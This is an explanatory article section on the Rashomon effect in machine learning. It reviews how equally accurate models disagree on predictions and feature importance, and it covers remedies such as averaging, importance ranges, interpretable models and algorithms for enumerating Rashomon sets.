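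Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of those releases. By the formula that Singh and Castillo derive, this figure could be as low as 55% for 78 models that are each wrong on a third of cases. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the releases. Yet the points they assigned to individual features varied widely, much as the quartet's models have conflicting profiles despite their strongly correlated errors.

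More than 560 of the releases would still have received a different prediction from at least one model, mostly cases near the threshold. The study's design may have encouraged agreement, since all the models were of one kind and none could lower a person's score for an unfavorable feature. Singh and Castillo suggest that such constraints partly explain why they found less disagreement than earlier studies of criminal-justice data.

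In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) also found broad agreement between profiles. They trained 100 random forests, each on a different resample of 34,646 questionnaire responses, and the predicted risk of depression consistently declined with age. This is weaker evidence because the forests differed only in their resampled data and random draws. Adding a linear model or a neural network would have been a harder test.

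### Different predictions and different inputs

Neural networks can disagree more, even when they share a design. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five standard datasets. In some pools only the random starting weights varied, in others only the order of the training data, and in others only dropout, which switches off random units during training. The researchers counted a test case as ambiguous if any two near-equal networks in a pool classified it differently.

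On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, up to about 50% of test images were ambiguous. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of simpler pictures of clothing, the figure was typically below 20%. By the same measure, the recidivism models were ambiguous on about 30% of releases. One differing prediction among 100 networks is enough to make a case ambiguous, so this measure gives much higher figures than a comparison of two models. Any two of the CIFAR-10 networks could differ on at most 28% of images, because each was wrong on about 14%.

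Apicella and colleagues also found that models in larger Rashomon sets did not reliably disagree more. On the non-image datasets, varying the starting weights often produced the smallest sets and the most ambiguity, whereas varying the data order or dropout produced larger sets whose members agreed more. Every pool had 100 networks, so larger sets also had higher Rashomon ratios. These results are further reason to doubt that the ratio measures how much explanations differ.

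They then took pairs of networks that gave the same answer and compared which inputs had most influenced it. On the non-image data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest important inputs. Two networks can therefore give the same answer while relying on different inputs.

In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models agree on which features matter in driving scenes. The models predicted what a car would do from the distances, positions and movements of nearby objects. For each scene, the researchers ranked more than 40 features by their influence on each model's prediction, then compared the rankings on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). A set of 100 boosted-tree models, all within 2% of one another in performance, scored 0.32 on average. A set of 32 graph neural networks, which process the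 whole scene as a network of related objects, scored 0.07.

The full ranking overstates the disagreement because it counts differences in the order of features that hardly matter. The boosted-tree models agreed much better on which features were most influential, with scores of about 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The graph networks agreed less once the comparison went beyond the top feature.

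Spieker and colleagues could not determine whether the models had found equally valid reasons or some relied on coincidences in the training data. A car may stop because of a pedestrian on the crossing or a ball rolling into the road. The dataset's human labels identify the relevant objects, but not which of an object's many features made it relevant.

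## What to do when many models score equally well

### Average the models

Breiman's remedy was to average the models. When two models' predictions are averaged, the resulting MSE is the mean of their two MSEs minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions, so averaging helps most when the models disagree most. In the Rashomon couple, each model has an MSE of 0.041 and the mean squared difference is 0.144. Averaging the line and the step gives an MSE of about 0.0055, less than a seventh of either model's. Averaging helps far less in the quartet, where most of the error is noise that all four models share.

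But better predictions don't show which inputs matter. Fisher and colleagues object that the same problem may recur with averages, because many different averages may also fit the data equally well. A random forest is already an average over many trees, yet in the quartet it performs only as well as a single tree and shows an effect for $x_3$ that doesn't exist. Averaging all four profiles of $x_3$ probably wouldn't help either. Two rise, one is flat and one falls slightly, so the average would still rise.

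D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, has a different worry, that models with nearly identical test scores can differ in ways the scores don't measure. He and 39 colleagues at Google and elsewhere had trained several copies of image classifiers, language models, medical imaging systems and clinical risk predictors, usually changing only the random starting weights. The copies' test scores were nearly identical, but their results varied much more, sometimes by an order of magnitude, on stress tests of behavior such as accuracy on pixelated images or whether a prediction changes with the time of day in a medical record. Averaging could improve the results, but where the copies varied widely, the average could do worse than the best single copy.

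D'Amour compares this to averaging contradictory causal models that all fit the same data, which rarely gives the right answer. He would rather specify the problem better by writing requirements down as stress tests, defining exactly what the analysis should estimate, building in domain knowledge and collecting better data. For the quartet, better data could mean cases where $x_1$ and $x_3$ differ widely, which would help more than a fifth model. But somebody has to think of a requirement before testing it, and an analyst who never considered changing $x_2$ alone would not write a stress test for it.

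### Report a range of importance

Fisher and colleagues propose keeping all the good models and reporting how much they differ. They start with a single model's reliance on a predictor:

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the predictor scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}.$$

Scrambling gives each case the predictor's value from another, randomly chosen case. A reliance of 1 means the model's loss stays the same after scrambling, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles. The range from the smallest to the largest $MR$ in the Rashomon set is called model class reliance.

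A small example shows how wide this range can be. Suppose $y=x_1+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 2. The variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The class contains all linear models, and the tolerance is 10% of the lowest MSE.

| Model's prediction | MSE | MSE with $x_1$ scrambled | Reliance on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (the true function) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
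| $x_2$ | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| $2x_1-x_2$ | 2.2 | 9.8 | 4.5 |

All three models belong to the set, because $x_1-x_2$ has a variance of only 0.2 and adding or subtracting it raises the error only slightly. Over the whole set, reliance on $x_1$ ranges from about 1.0 to 4.5. An analyst who fitted only the best model would report 2.0 and not know that a nearly equal model ignores $x_1$. If the lower end of a predictor's range is high, every good model needs that predictor, and if the upper end is low, analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

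Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool with an undisclosed formula that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They modeled the violent-reoffending scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Scrambling age, prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony, all together, multiplied the loss of the good models in the class by 1.77 to 3.61. Scrambling race and sex together multiplied it by 1.00 to 1.56. That upper limit of 1.56 applies to COMPAS itself only if at least one of those good models relies on race and sex (or stand-ins for them) as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't verify.

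Scrambling also creates the same unrealistic cases as partial dependence. The model $2x_1-x_2$ has such a high reliance partly because scrambling pairs large values of $x_1$ with small values of $x_2$. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version that swaps $x_1$ only between cases with the same $x_2$. In the example, this shrinks the range to about 1.0 to 1.35. The conditional version measures only how much a model needs the information that $x_1$ alone supplies, and it is hard to estimate when exact matches are rare. Neither version measures direction, so a range for $x_3$ in the quartet would not show whether the models treat its effect as positive or negative.

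### Choose a simple model

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) regard the Rashomon set mostly as good news. If many models are equally accurate, some of them are probably simple enough to read, fair by a chosen measure, or consistent with what experts know, and an analyst can pick one of those without losing accuracy.

Their main example is a set of credit histories that the scoring company FICO released for a competition in explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated for a person to follow. The organizers assumed that no readable model would be as accurate as a black box. Rudin and colleagues report test AUCs between 0.757 and 0.806 for seven kinds of model, and a two-layer additive model that they consider interpretable scored highest. A decision tree with seven leaves has an accuracy of about 72%, similar to that of boosted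 trees and an eight-layer neural network. As in the quartet, the models use the inputs differently. Scrambling the data on how much of their available revolving credit people use raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% but does not affect the additive model.

The theoretical argument is based on the assumption that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. If the Rashomon set has room for four non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four. A larger set has room for more balls.

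Noise is one reason for large sets of models that score about equally well. Noisy outcomes make a model's loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models overfit more easily. The analyst sees the overfitting in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are close to the best.

The argument has limits, some of which Rudin and colleagues point out. If a complicated function determines the outcome without noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Large sets also occur without noise when the categories are far apart, as with MNIST's handwritten digits, where almost any method works. Moving to a simpler class of models is the analyst's decision rather than a property of the data. The experiments on real data showed that a larger share of good models need not mean more disagreement among them. The geometric step also fails where no simple model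 comes close, for instance when a tree with few leaves must approximate a steep smooth curve.

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin replies that Breiman's simple models were linear equations and trees grown by a greedy algorithm, and that modern optimizers find much better small trees. She also points out that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman much the same in 2001. Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights, but Breiman called it an exception.

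A readable model can still be wrong about the world. The quartet's tree is easy to read, and a reader would conclude from it that $x_2$ has no effect. Rudin wouldn't recommend reading it that way, since she treats interpretability and causation as separate. For example, past crimes help predict future ones without causing them. For causal questions, she prefers methods that don't depend on a single model, such as comparing nearly identical cases that differ in one variable. Her advice is good for someone who needs a model to use, but it doesn't help a scientist decide which of the quartet's accounts to believe.

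### Question the models

In his 2023 essay, Biecek recommends looking at many good models at once to separate relationships that the data support from artifacts of a modeling technique. An analyst who did this with the quartet could report that the outcome rises with $x_1$, because all four models' profiles rise, but would have to leave open how it depends on $x_2$ and $x_3$. Agreement isn't proof, since models can share an error. Biecek warns that comparing variables one by one becomes difficult when there are hundreds.

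Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that research on explanations has mixed up two purposes. BLUE explanations are for the people a model affects, such as patients or bank customers. They concern responsibility, law, trust and ethics, and need to be simple. RED explanations are for the people who build and audit models. They are used for research on data and for exploring and debugging models, and can be as technical as necessary if they are faithful to the model. The colors also refer to computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses. For a model that ranks people for vaccination by their risk of dying from Covid, a BLUE explanation would help a patient or doctor trust the ranking, while a RED explanation would help researchers find errors in the model or learn about a new disease.

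Comparing the models in a Rashomon set is part of what Biecek and Samek call RED explainable AI, which uses explanations to learn from data and to explore and debug models. They suggest choosing among the models by how robust they are, how well they fit domain knowledge and how much they reduce possible discrimination. An analyst who wants to learn from the data rather than make predictions doesn't have to choose, and can ask whether the data have one clear description or several.

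Rudin would accept those criteria. She and her colleagues also want users to explore many models, and they have an interactive display of 1,365 near-best decision trees for a reoffending dataset. Both sides reject the habit of training one model and trusting it because it scores well. They disagree about black boxes. In a well-known 2019 paper, Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can make a bad model look justified, while RED methods exist to find faults and are most needed where the stakes are high. They also reject the division into interpretable models and black boxes. They argue that a linear model or tree with hundreds of variables is hard to understand, and that calling it transparent creates the illusion that it is correct and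 unbiased.

That last point hardly applies to a tree with seven leaves. Rudin and colleagues also object that a person who receives an explanation of a black box can't check whether it is faithful or complete, and that companies have reasons to keep their models secret. RED methods don't answer this objection. Biecek and Samek expect some RED methods to stay inside companies as a competitive advantage, in which case the people affected would never see the results. Rudin and colleagues would make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, except where a model is perfectly accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where no interpretable model is practical.

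Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, are far more complex than a seven-leaf decision tree. Biecek and Samek think exploring and debugging are even more essential for these models, because people apply them to tasks nobody considered during training. In the BLUE approach, researchers test whether a model's output is truthful and consistent with human values. In the RED approach, they study how the model works inside, for example by locating and editing the facts it stores.

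Questioning a black box and building a readable model can be combined. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on a keynote by Rudin, describes how her team examined a black box that predicted breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. They found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, then built a much simpler model around that signal that performed nearly as well.

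### Check the explanations

An analyst who compares models through explanations needs to know that the explanations are right. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, show that common scores for explanation quality can hide important differences between models. They take a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features, and a near-equal one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Six common scores compare an explanation with a model's weights only by which features come first, in what order and with what sign. Any explanation therefore gets the same scores for both models, although the first feature matters relatively less in the second.

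Explanation tools that alter inputs, such as partial dependence, can also be manipulated. Someone could build a model that discriminates on every real case but behaves differently on inputs that never occur, so that the tool points to a harmless feature. When Rawal and colleagues tested this on credit and criminal-justice data, two existing scores for judging explanations, which also alter inputs, failed to rate the correct explanation higher in half of the tests.

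Their own score, AXE, did so in every test. It takes the features an explanation ranks as most important, finds real cases with similar values of those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the case being explained. This avoids artificial inputs, but a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. In the quartet, $x_3$ would predict the tree's output fairly well, though the tree uses only $x_1$. Because AXE uses only real cases, it also can't test what would happen if $x_2$ changed alone.

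### People whose outcome depends on the choice

A bank or a prison service normally uses one model. If an equally accurate model would have given someone the opposite decision, that person's outcome may depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed. D'Amour reports that changing only the seed affected how sensitive medical imaging models were to camera type and how sensitive clinical risk models were to physicians' behavior. Equal accuracy may satisfy an institution that counts its total errors, but which people are affected by those errors depends on the model it uses.

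Choosing a readable model doesn't remove the disagreement between models that score almost equally well. Those in the Catalan prison study were all simple point systems, and they still disagreed about hundreds of releases. But a readable model lets people see how their points add up, and an institution that picked it for its fairness has a reason for the choice. Averaging several models reduces the role of luck in which one is used. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which averaged models on standard fairness datasets were fair without correction, which suggests that some of the unfairness other researchers had corrected came from the chance choice of a single model.

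The method of Fisher and colleagues can also give the range of risks that good models predict for one person. An institution could instead send a case to a human reviewer whenever that range crosses the decision threshold. This would be expensive with a generous tolerance, which admits more models, widens the ranges and so sends more cases to review.

### Compute the whole set

Reporting a range or making an informed choice between models requires the whole Rashomon set, or at least a good sample of it. In the quartet paper, Biecek and his co-authors called describing the whole set an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty is the set's size. With 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees of depth 4. By 2022, an algorithm called TreeFARMS could list all the good small trees, but the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of features and the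 depth of the trees.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster approximation. PRAXIS scores each tree by its number of errors plus a penalty for every leaf, and sets a limit slightly above the lowest score it can find quickly. For each possible split, a fast method completes the branches on both sides. If the resulting tree's score exceeds the limit, PRAXIS discards the split and everything below it. Otherwise it repeats the process inside each branch. The fast method doesn't always find the best completion, so PRAXIS can miss some good trees, but it regularly recovers almost all of the set with orders of magnitude less time and memory. With $n$ cases, $k$ features and a maximum depth $d$, its running time is at most proportional to $n k^3 d^3$ for each tree in the set, whereas earlier methods could need exponential time per tree.

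PRAXIS works on yes/no features and yes/no outcomes, so it couldn't handle the quartet's numerical outcome. Even a complete list of trees would leave out the other three models. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, search across kinds of model. Their set can include linear models, trees and neural networks, and since nobody can list every member, they collect a sample. Their algorithm trains some models, predicts the errors of the untrained ones, then trains the one that would most reduce the uncertainty about which models are best and which are within the tolerance. It matched or beat the alternatives on nine datasets. Ewald and colleagues also found that a feature's importance can vary substantially between kinds of model, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through only one kind.

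Their search covers only models that a training procedure can produce from the data at some setting. Ordinary procedures would be unlikely to produce the model $2x_1-x_2$ in the example above, although that model's error is within the tolerance. The ranges from such a search show how far analysts using standard methods might disagree, but they can be much narrower than the ranges across all models within the tolerance.
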